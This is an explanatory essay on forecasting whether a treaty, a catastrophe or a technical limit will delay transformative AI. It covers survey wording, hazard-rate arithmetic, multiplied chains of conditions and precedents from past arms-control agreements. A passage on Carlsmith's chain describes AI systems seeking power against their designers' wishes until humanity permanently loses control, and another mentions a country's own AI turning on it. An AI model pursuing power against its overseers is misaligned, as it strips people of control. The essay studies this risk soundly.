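# Forecasting whether a treaty, a catastrophe or a technical limit will hold back transformative AI

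## What these forecasts ask

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of human labor, or change the economy on a comparable scale. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Most give a date assuming that nothing stops or slows its development. A smaller number estimate how likely a constraint is to halt or delay it. The constraint might be an agreement or rule that limits development, a catastrophe such as nuclear war, or a technical limit such as a shortage of electricity or a failure of current methods to keep improving.

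### The clause on disruption

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. In autumn 2023 it surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. It asked 1,714 of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that these respondents were first told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". On that assumption, their combined answers gave a 10% chance that such machines would be feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

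The instruction is older than the AI Impacts surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, used the same words in a poll of 170 AI specialists in 2012 and 2013. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2011 poll had a narrower version, "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". A treaty is not a catastrophe, so respondents in 2011 still had to allow for a treaty. The later wording doesn't make clear whether a treaty is ruled out. A respondent who would welcome a pause in AI development might not consider it "negative", while another might see any ban on research as an obvious disruption of science.

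A date given under such an instruction is a forecast without disruption, meaning it assumes no deliberate slowdown and no catastrophe. It expresses a conditional probability, the chance of one event given that another has happened. An all-things-considered forecast also covers the excluded cases, because it includes every constraint the forecaster thinks possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks disruption has a 20% chance, and gives AI a 50% chance of arriving by some year without disruption and a 10% chance with it. The all-things-considered figure is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

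Technical limits need more care, because a forecast that assumes no disruption already includes some doubt about them. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which machine intelligence would be 90% likely, 16.5% of respondents chose "never", even though Müller and Bostrom had told them to assume that science would continue. Their answer implies more than a 10% chance that machine intelligence will never arrive. A forecaster who starts from such answers and then lowers the probability again for technical limits risks counting the same doubt twice.

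The surveys don't clearly show how much the instruction matters. AI Impacts left it out of a similar question, put to other respondents, about when machines could do every human occupation better and more cheaply. The date for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than the date from the question that included the instruction. Grace and colleagues allow that respondents might have been expecting major disruption, but they also note that the occupations question followed a series of questions about particular jobs, and that people may have understood "occupations" and "tasks" differently. Small changes of format had large effects elsewhere in the survey. Respondents who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put the 50% date for machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several fixed years put it 34 years away. The 69-year gap is therefore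 poor evidence about constraints. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the first survey in the series, also found a large gap, with 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

Some forecasters spell out what they exclude. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, assumed no large catastrophe (they name solar flares, pandemics and nuclear war), no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no significant break in supply chains. Others have been less clear. The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes regular AI forecasts, acknowledged in August 2026 that its supplementary materials had implied an adjustment for non-technical slowdowns, although some of its forecasters had assumed there would be none. It decided to make all its future forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically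 feasible. The group still describes its final dates as "all-things-considered", meaning that the forecasters have corrected their model for possible errors, shortages of data and similar problems, but not for treaties or wars.

### Never, after a date, or later than otherwise

Saying that something will "stop" transformative AI can mean that the AI never arrives, that it arrives after a stated date, or that it arrives later than it otherwise would have. People often treat these as the same claim, but their probabilities can be very different.

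Suppose that transformative AI would arrive in 2032 if nobody interfered, but governments sign a treaty in 2030 that holds it back until 2038. The treaty delays it by six years, which changes the answer to "Will it arrive by 2035?" from yes to no. The answer to "Will it arrive by 2040?" or "Will it ever arrive?" is yes with or without the treaty.

A "no" by the deadline doesn't prove that a treaty or a catastrophe delayed transformative AI. If the technology would have taken until 2045 anyway, the answer for 2035 would still be "no".

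Forecasters tend to prefer questions with a date because somebody can eventually check the answer. Nobody can confirm "never" within a lifetime, so a distant deadline such as 2100 often stands in for it. A delay is even harder to check because it is the difference between when AI arrived and when it would have arrived otherwise, and nobody can observe the second date.

### Which AI, and how soon

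Forecasters also differ about what it is that arrives. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) lays out a sequence of milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all of the project's research as well. The group's test is whether a company would rather rely on the AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI.
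- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts at almost all cognitive tasks.
- Artificial superintelligence is far better than the best humans at those tasks.

SAR is an event inside a company rather than transformative AI itself. It matters to forecasters because an AI that can do AI research might quickly build better ones. The speed is uncertain. In the group's simulations, the step from SAR to superintelligence sometimes takes months, and sometimes the process stalls until more computing power becomes available. TED-AI comes much closer to transformative AI, but its definition covers only cognitive work and sets no limit on cost.

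AI may also be able to do a job before it is actually used to do it. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the writer Scott Alexander, defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Alexander separately estimates how long it will be before AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives even odds that this takes less than ten years, with regulation as the main reason it might take longer. A law that kept AI out of hospitals and courts would delay the economic change without delaying the development of the AI, so it would count as a constraint only if transformative AI is defined by its economic effects rather than its abilities.

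The forecasts of late 2026 are very far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project's forecast of 10 November, is at the short end. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks it is somewhat too aggressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports much longer timelines from the institute's standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts). According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defines AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

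| Forecast | Milestone | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% chance in 2027 |
| Astral Codex Ten, before the November forecasts | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
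| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | AGI, as judged by the panel | Median expert: by 2050 |

Some of the gap between these forecasts comes from timing. The institute's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May. In November, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI progress at the developer Anthropic was about twice its historical rate. The recent record also gives some reason to doubt slow forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that nearly all forecasters had expected less progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

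The forecasts also answer different questions. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown", and Mowshowitz notes that pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development) or an outright pause would make the timelines longer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half of them would agree that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The panel's date of 2050 is therefore conditional on AGI being recognised this century. It may also be later than the arrival of AGI, since the panelists have to notice AGI and then agree that it exists. As the institute summarises it, the question includes no instruction to set wars or treaties aside, so the panel's date could include some allowance for constraints that the November forecasts leave out. The published figures do not show the size of any such allowance,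 and the gap of two decades or more between the forecasts does not measure it.

### Base rates and yearly chances

To put the constraints back, a forecaster needs a probability for each of them, and usually starts with a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class. In an invented example, if governments had tried to halt twenty earlier technologies and succeeded with three, the base rate would be 15%. Disagreements are nearly always about which cases belong in the reference class. A forecaster who counts only technologies with large military value will get a different number from one who counts every product that a government has ever banned, and both can defend their choice.

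For events that could strike in any year, forecasters use a hazard rate: the chance that the event happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. A type of disaster that has occurred once in 200 years suggests a hazard rate of about 0.5%, although a single case is thin evidence. Call the rate *h*. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one event in *n* years is whatever remains:

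1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

If a danger has a 0.5% chance of occurring each year, the chance that it occurs within twenty years is 1 − 0.995^20, or 9.5%. Within two years, it is 1.0%. A forecaster who expects transformative AI in twenty years therefore has to allow for a chance of disruption more than nine times as large as one who expects it in two. When forecasts that assume no disruption get shorter, dangers whose probability accumulates slowly matter less, even if the world has become no safer.

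A disaster does not necessarily stop AI, so the result still needs to be multiplied by the chance that the disaster, if it happens, halts or delays AI. If that chance is one half, 9.5% becomes a little under 5%. The formula also assumes that the yearly rate stays constant. This may be tolerable for pandemics, but it describes treaties poorly. Governments are presumably more likely to act as AI becomes more capable, so the rate could climb steeply just before transformative AI arrives. A technical limit has no natural yearly rate, because the available chips, power and methods are either enough to reach transformative AI or not.

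Putting a single expected date into the formula can also understate the risk. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a range of dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo's range was narrow, with a median of November 2027 and a 90% chance by April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, but his forecast did not reach 90% until October 2070. At an annual hazard rate of 0.5%, the chance of disaster between August 2026 and Lifland's median is 1.7%, but it rises to almost 20% if the wait lasts until October 2070. Lifland gives a 10% chance to a wait at least that long, and those long waits alone contribute about 2 percentage points to the overall risk, more than the 1.7% calculated from the median.

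## Multiplying a chain of conditions

A forecaster can cover treaties, catastrophes and technical limits in a single number by listing everything that has to go right and multiplying the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, did this with ten conditions and got 0.4%. Ari Allyn-Feuer was working on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the essay for a contest held by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

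The contest defined AGI as something like AI that can quickly and affordably learn to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to mean $25 an hour and required the AI to be used on a large scale by 2043. An AI as intelligent as a person but too expensive to replace most workers would not count.

### The ten conditions

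Each probability is the chance that a condition is met if the earlier conditions in the list have been met. For example, the 40% for fast learning is the chance of fast learning if the right algorithms already exist.

| Condition, by 2043 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns faster than humans | 40% | Many skills take people decades of practice, one attempt after another |
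| Running the AI costs under $25 an hour | 16% | At 2023 prices, as much computing as the brain does would cost at least 10,000 times too much |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | The trend is good, but robots are still much worse than human bodies |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46% | Easy if AI needs little computing power, nearly impossible if it needs a lot |
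| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Governments will probably act once jobs and national security seem at risk |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | An expensive superhuman AI might warn people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | China may invade Taiwan, and rivals may attack a country that is close to AGI |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | Engineered pandemics become more likely as biotechnology spreads |
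| A depression does not derail progress | 95% | The US has had about one technology-slowing depression in 200 years |

Some of these figures are judgements. For the figure on algorithms, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four problems that had resisted years of work: walking robots, self-driving cars, radiology, and the simulation of a worm with only 302 neurons. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would outdo radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Seven years later there was a shortage of radiologists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concluded that something fundamental was still missing, but they still estimated 60% because researchers had made large advances in the previous decade and had twenty years left.

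The condition on learning is mainly about time. A person needs 20 to 30 years to master a complex job. AI of human ability that appeared in the late 2030s and learned as slowly would miss the deadline. Developers might avoid the problem with realistic simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies that practise in parallel and share what they learn. The authors thought it unlikely that these methods would work for nearly every job in time.

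The 16% for running costs is calculated from two uncertain quantities, the amount of computing that AI needs and its price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, which is near the top of the range in an earlier report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. On 2023 chips, that much computing would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. AI might need far less computing than the brain, or far more, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders spread their probability evenly over ten levels, from less than 1/100,000 of the brain's computing to more than 100,000 times as much. For chips, they give a 50% chance that a dollar buys about ten times as much computing as in 2023, a 40% chance of about a hundred times, an 8% chance of even more, and a 2% chance of no improvement.

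They then add up the combinations that cost less than $25 an hour. The lowest level, at which AI needs less than 1/100,000 of the brain's computing, has a 10% probability. It is cheap enough in almost any case, so it contributes about 10 percentage points. The next level is cheap enough only if chips improve at least a hundredfold, which has a 48% chance, so it contributes 4.8 points. The other combinations add about one point in total. Nearly two-thirds of the 16% therefore comes from a single guess, the 10% probability of the lowest level.

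The 46% chance of having enough chips and power is an average over seven equally likely levels of need. The levels range from fewer than 100,000 wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, to more than a billion, each with a matching need for electricity. The chance of meeting both needs is 98% at the two lowest levels, then 86%, 34% and 3%, and less than 1% at the two highest.

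Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40% and the chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline at 75%, which multiply to a 30% chance of derailment. For pandemics, they combine a 5% chance that a natural one causes the delay with a 5% chance that an engineered one does. For depressions, they convert a rate of one every 200 years into a 10% chance over twenty years, then halve it because not every depression would delay AI for long enough. They have no such calculation for regulation, so their figure is a guess based on technologies that societies have held back, including nuclear power and human cloning.

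### How much each constraint contributes

The ten conditions fall into two groups. The five technical ones give:

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 = 1.06%

The five derailment terms give:

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 37.7%

Multiplying 1.06% by 37.7% gives 0.40%. The result is low mainly because of the technical conditions. Even a reader certain that no law, war, pandemic or depression would get in the way would arrive at only about 1%.

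Among the derailment terms, the two for a deliberate slowdown (by people, or on the advice of an AI) leave a 63% chance of staying on course, and the three for catastrophes leave 60%. Together they give a 62% chance of derailment, but this applies only to worlds that would otherwise have reached AGI by 2043, which have a probability of about 1%. On these figures, the chance that a slowdown or a catastrophe prevents AGI by 2043 is only about two-thirds of one percent, and in nearly all other cases the technology would have been late anyway.

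The result also depends on how transformative AI is defined. TED-AI, the AI Futures Project's milestone for cognitive work, does not require robots or a particular running cost. Removing those two conditions raises the product from 0.4% to 4.2%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

The multiplication itself is valid. The probability that two things both happen is always the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first, whether or not the two are related. But the probability of the second given the first is hard to judge.

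Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for a common mistake in which someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and gets a tiny product. He objects that people can do this to almost any event, including ones that then happen. They fail to picture a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

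Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss a 2015 forecast by the election forecaster Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. Multiplying these chances gives about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be above 50%. With 50% for the first stage and 80% for each of the other five, the product would have been 16%.

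In the online discussion of the 2043 estimate, one critic made the same objection to the derailment terms. Much of the risk from war comes from Taiwan, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. But by that point in the chain, industry has already expanded chip production enormously, and with many new factories, the world would probably depend less on Taiwan. The critic also argued that heavy regulation would slow work on both algorithms and chips, so a world that has met the technical conditions has probably not been heavily regulated.

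Sanders accepted that the figure for Taiwan might be too pessimistic because it relied too heavily on where factories were in 2023. The point about regulation is harder to settle. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect governments to become more willing to act as AGI gets closer, which lowers the probability of transformative AI.

The technical conditions have a similar problem. Most of the 16% probability for running costs comes from scenarios in which AI needs very little computing. Those scenarios should also need fewer chips, yet the next calculation still gives three-sevenths of its weight to the three levels of need at or above 100 million wafers. It includes them because training an AI might take far more computing than running it. Dropping those three levels raises the probability for chips and power from 46% to 79%.

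Changing a few terms shows which of these disputes matter most:

| Change to the published figures | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4% |
| War and regulation raised from 70% to 90% each | 0.7% |
| The same, with chips and power raised to 79% | 1.1% |
| Only fast learning and running costs raised, to 90% each | 5.1% |
| Fast learning, running costs, and chips and power raised to 90% each | 9.9% |
| Those three, plus war and regulation, raised to 90% each | 16.4% |

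The critic may well be right about Taiwan, but correcting the derailment terms barely changes the total. The two lowest technical terms matter far more. The critic also argued that better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper computing and better robots were all aspects of one trend. For terms that rise and fall together, the paper suggests keeping the least likely one and setting the others to 100%. If all five technical conditions moved together, only the 16% term would remain of the five, and the final estimate would be 6%.

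A chain also treats each condition as something that either blocks AGI or doesn't, although most obstacles only make it harder. If AGI would otherwise have arrived in 2035, a war that delays it by three years moves it to 2038, still before the 2043 deadline. An unusually good algorithm can make up for a shortage of chips. Sanders replied that the derailment terms already allow for this, because they give the chance that a war or pandemic delays AGI beyond 2043, not the chance that one happens. That answers the objection for any single event, but it also depends on the paper's assumption that AGI, if it came by 2043, would probably come in the last five years, when even a short delay could push it past the deadline.

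### The routes left out

The list includes five events that could delay AGI but none that could speed it up. The critic who raised Taiwan proposed three that could: an international race like the race to the Moon, an expensive superhuman AI that supplies key scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of bringing AGI by 2043 to a world that would otherwise miss the date, the chance that at least one does so is 14%. Since about 99% of worlds would otherwise miss the date, this raises the overall probability from 0.4% to about 14%. Even if each chance is only 1%, the overall probability rises to about 3%.

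The 5% figures were only illustrative, and the critic conceded that getting a world decades behind schedule back on time would be much harder than delaying one barely on schedule. But small chances of a lucky break can outweigh everything else in an estimate that starts from 1%. Sanders agreed that the essay had given these possibilities no explicit probability, and that including them was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers.

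Allyn-Feuer and Sanders deny committing the fallacy. They say they chose broad conditions that don't depend on any particular kind of algorithm, so few routes should fall outside them. They also say they adjusted for the earlier steps by assuming that a world heading for AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than today's world does, and would face more danger from war, regulation and engineered pandemics but less from natural pandemics.

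They also ran the same chain for 2100 and got 41%. With more time, most of the technical conditions become likely, and a war or a depression matters only if its effects last for decades. This shows that a chain of conditions can produce a high number, and that the short deadline is much of the reason the 2043 estimate is as low as 0.4%. It doesn't show that the individual figures for 2043 are right, and neither version includes unexpected events that would help.

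Businesses often use the same method to predict how many website visitors will buy something, and one defender noted that it works fairly well there. But a business can measure how many people complete each step, while forecasters have no large set of past attempts to build AGI from which to measure how often each condition is met.

### Splitting the outcome into routes

People can make the opposite mistake by dividing an outcome into many separate routes and adding up their probabilities. Psychologists call this an unpacking effect. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, asked students how likely it was that a death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. These categories cover the same deaths, but the average answers added up to 73%.

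People give too little weight to possibilities that are missing from a list. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. When the researchers removed some branches, people should have moved all the missing probability to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake.

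A market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, contains such a list for AI. Yudkowsky opened it in 2023 to ask why AGI turned out okay, if it did, with "okay" meaning that the future achieves at least 20% of its potential value. In one option, countries coordinate worldwide to prevent powerful AGI until people find a safer way forward. In another, civilisation collapses before anyone builds AGI, and a wiser one replaces it. The market listed more than ten other routes. Yudkowsky also added a joke option, in which reality is so impressed by the number of separate routes that it makes a good outcome more likely.

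The market's prices must add up to 100%, so listing more routes can't raise the total and can only take probability away from whatever the list leaves out. Someone who judges the routes one at a time has no such limit. If they give fifteen mutually exclusive routes a modest 5% each, the total is already 75%.

The prices also don't give the probability of a treaty or a collapse. In one early tally, the options for worldwide coordination, collapse, and a crash programme to enhance human intelligence had a combined 10.4%, but this is a share of the good outcomes only. If a good outcome has a 50% chance, the three routes together have about a 5% chance. The figure also leaves out cases where countries sign a treaty or civilisation collapses and things still go badly.

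A forecaster who unpacks the constraints on AI, considering American law, Chinese law, a treaty, a war over Taiwan, a nuclear war and a pandemic in turn, will probably reach a higher total than one who only asks whether anything will stop AI. The five derailment terms in the 2043 estimate are a list of this kind. Each condition that must hold is also a way to fail, so adding conditions for success lengthens the list of possible failures. Unpacking can therefore make AGI look unlikely or a good outcome look likely, depending on which one the forecaster divides up.

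In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that a neutral starting probability depends heavily on how the possible futures are divided. They list 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which would give a probability of 9%, but note that a list with the numbers reversed would give 91%.

### Carlsmith's chain

Carlsmith, whose work on the brain came up earlier, used a chain for a different question in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems that seek power against their designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe. His six premises were:

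- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems with advanced abilities that can plan and act strategically (65%).
- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build safe ones than unsafe ones that are still attractive to use (40%).
- Some of the unsafe ones seek power in ways that do great damage (65%).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
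- The loss of control is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probabilities are enough to produce that increase. For example, adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and setting the last to 100% gives 13%.

Multiplying moderate probabilities makes a catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's chain and the technology itself look unlikely in the chain for 2043. A forecaster who is reluctant to go above 80% or 90% on any step will tend to doubt whatever outcome is at the end, so a low product is weak evidence until somebody has checked the steps. The constraints also enter Carlsmith's argument differently, because neither technical limits nor a treaty has its own term. Technical limits mostly affect the first premise, and a treaty could lower the probability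 of the second by weakening the incentives to build advanced AI systems.

### The technical steps in late 2026

Three of the five technical conditions look different three years later. The first is the algorithms. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. It is now hard to argue that the algorithms lack something fundamental, at least for work done on a computer. Self-driving cars, one of the paper's main examples of slow progress, now carry paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

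Learning has also turned out to be less of an obstacle than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared. Models did not need decades of practice to become good at programming, where a computer can check an answer within seconds. The worry is still reasonable for jobs with slow or costly feedback, such as Sanders's examples of teaching children to swim and running a company.

Running costs have changed the most. If useful AI needed as much computing as the paper estimates for the brain, a day of its work would be very expensive. Models already do many professional tasks for less than a person would charge, so for those tasks the lowest computing levels in the paper's calculation must be about right. If we kept only the two lowest of the ten levels, weighted them equally and left the paper's figures for chips unchanged, the probability would be 74% instead of 16%. The jobs that AI can't yet do might need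 much more computing, so 74% could be too high for "nearly all" work.

There is less reason to change the figure for robots. Chip and power production has grown quickly since 2023, but that doesn't mean it can keep growing.

Suppose the probabilities for the algorithms and fast learning each rise to 90% and the probability for running costs rises to 74%, with everything else unchanged. The technical conditions then give 16.5% instead of 1.06%. Including the derailment terms lowers this to 6.2%, a drop of about 10 percentage points, compared with less than one in 2023. As the technical obstacles shrink, treaties and catastrophes account for more of the remaining doubt.

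Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose their probabilities of derailment for a twenty-year forecast, and they advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to reduce them substantially. That advice suits pandemics and depressions better than regulation, which may become more likely as AGI gets close.

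## Judging the chance of an international agreement

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 30% chance that regulation would derail progress, but they did not calculate that figure. Forecasters who want a firmer estimate look at how often states have agreed to limit other technologies, and at the reasons governments now have for limiting AI or leaving it alone. Both approaches depend on what counts as an agreement. The United States and China could set up a hotline or promise regular talks without slowing AI. To halt or delay transformative AI, they would have to limit something that developers need.

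### What states would have to sign

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of this kind, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The treaty's main limit is on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing models.

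A cap on computing power becomes less effective over time because better algorithms produce more capable AI with the same amount of computation. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose a ban on research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce the cap by locating AI chips, tracking new ones from the factory and monitoring how their owners use them. They would have to rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblower reports to catch banned research.

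The draft begins with an Executive Council of the United States and China, but two countries would not be enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years before someone else caught up. Members would use export controls and sanctions to pressure other states, and would disrupt dangerous projects if necessary.

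In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed story in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A deal between the two countries starts in 2029 and allows far more computing power than the MIRI draft but much less secrecy. Each country regulates its own companies, the companies publish their research, and both governments keep AI below a ceiling that they raise together. The governments ban any "intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve AI faster than people can follow. In the mid-2030s they hold AI at TED-AI, the level of top human experts, while researchers work on safety.

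Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the two countries would check on each other. They would start with new chips, which are fairly easy to control because few companies design them and few factories make them. Inspectors would then trace existing chips through customer records and look for large data centres, which use as much electricity as a power plant produces. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of the chips. The governments would move these into data centres that both sides can audit, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop.

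The scenario puts China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, so that each country can destroy the other's without a war if the deal breaks down.

| | Draft by Scher and colleagues | *AI 2040: Plan A* |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The US and China, then as many states as possible | The US and China, then every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain |
| What it limits | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | Rapid self-improvement by AI, and ability above a shared ceiling |
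| How states check | They track chips, monitor their use and interview researchers | They audit nearly all data centres and read the published research |
| What happens to cheats | Sanctions, and disruption of their projects | The loss of their newest data centres |
| How long it lasts | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Until about 2040, or longer if the safety problems remain |

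### What past agreements suggest

Nuclear weapons are the usual comparison. In 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Serious limits came only after the two countries had nearly gone to war over Cuba in 1962 and France and China had built their own bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles followed in 1972.

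States have kept these agreements fairly well. Four countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 launchers, according to the Quincy Institute. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

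Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are hard to make and hard to hide in large quantities. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, discussed the nuclear comparison in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He sees a similarity in the leading power restraining itself to get a deal. He also sees a large difference, which is that a country's own AI might turn on it, while its bombs are very unlikely to. That gives governments an additional reason to hold back. But limiting AI might cost a country a great deal of income, whereas giving up some warheads cost little.

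*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, finds that the arguments against an AI deal are not obviously stronger than those against a nuclear deal in the late 1940s. The reviewer thinks the Baruch Plan came reasonably close to working, but is worried by how long a real agreement then took.

Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers agreed to limit their battleships, mainly because none of them wanted to pay for another building race. They mostly respected the limits, but put money into cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed two years later. Like today's largest data centres, battleships were expensive, easy to see and confined to a few countries. The move to cruisers suggests that AI companies under a cap on training compute might put their effort into better algorithms.

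States banned biological weapons faster. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972. The convention has no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for almost twenty years. A ban on AI research would have much the same weakness, but a cap on chips would not. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* cites both the naval treaty and the biological weapons ban as warnings that harmless-looking talks can lead to limits that let rivals catch up.

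The most successful agreement is the one on ozone. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could damage the ozone layer. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. When emissions of one banned gas rose in the 2010s, researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again. But these gases made up only a small part of the economy, and industry had substitutes for them, whereas nobody has a substitute for advanced AI.

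Scientists have sometimes stopped work without a treaty. In 1974 a group of American biologists asked colleagues everywhere to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Researchers complied until February 1975, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to replace the halt with safety rules. The pause lasted only about seven months, and it affected a small field in which hardly anyone was making money yet. In 2015 an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create babies from edited embryos before the safety questions had been settled, but in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had done it.

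Forecasters can get almost any base rate from this history. Take the six attempts at an agreement between states, namely the Baruch Plan, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the missile limits that began in 1972, the naval treaty, the biological weapons ban and the Montreal Protocol:

| What counts as success | Cases | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| States reached an agreement | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| They reached one, and the main parties kept it for ten years | 4 of 6 | 67% |
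| The same, counting only limits on the leading powers' own weapons | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| They reached one within ten years of the technology's first use | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The top row is certainly too high for AI, because people remember treaties and forget the technologies that nobody managed to restrict. If a fuller list added fourteen weapons that states never limited, its 83% would fall to 25%. The zero in the bottom row is too low, since six cases can't show that something is impossible. A standard correction for small samples adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, which gives one in eight, or about 13%.

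The bottom row matters most to anyone who expects transformative AI within a few years. The naval treaty came 16 years after Britain launched the first modern battleship, and the missile limits came 15 years after the first test of an intercontinental missile. But a forecaster could also count from the event that frightened people. Governments agreed on the ozone treaty only two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, although they had ignored or debated the chemists' warning for a decade before that.

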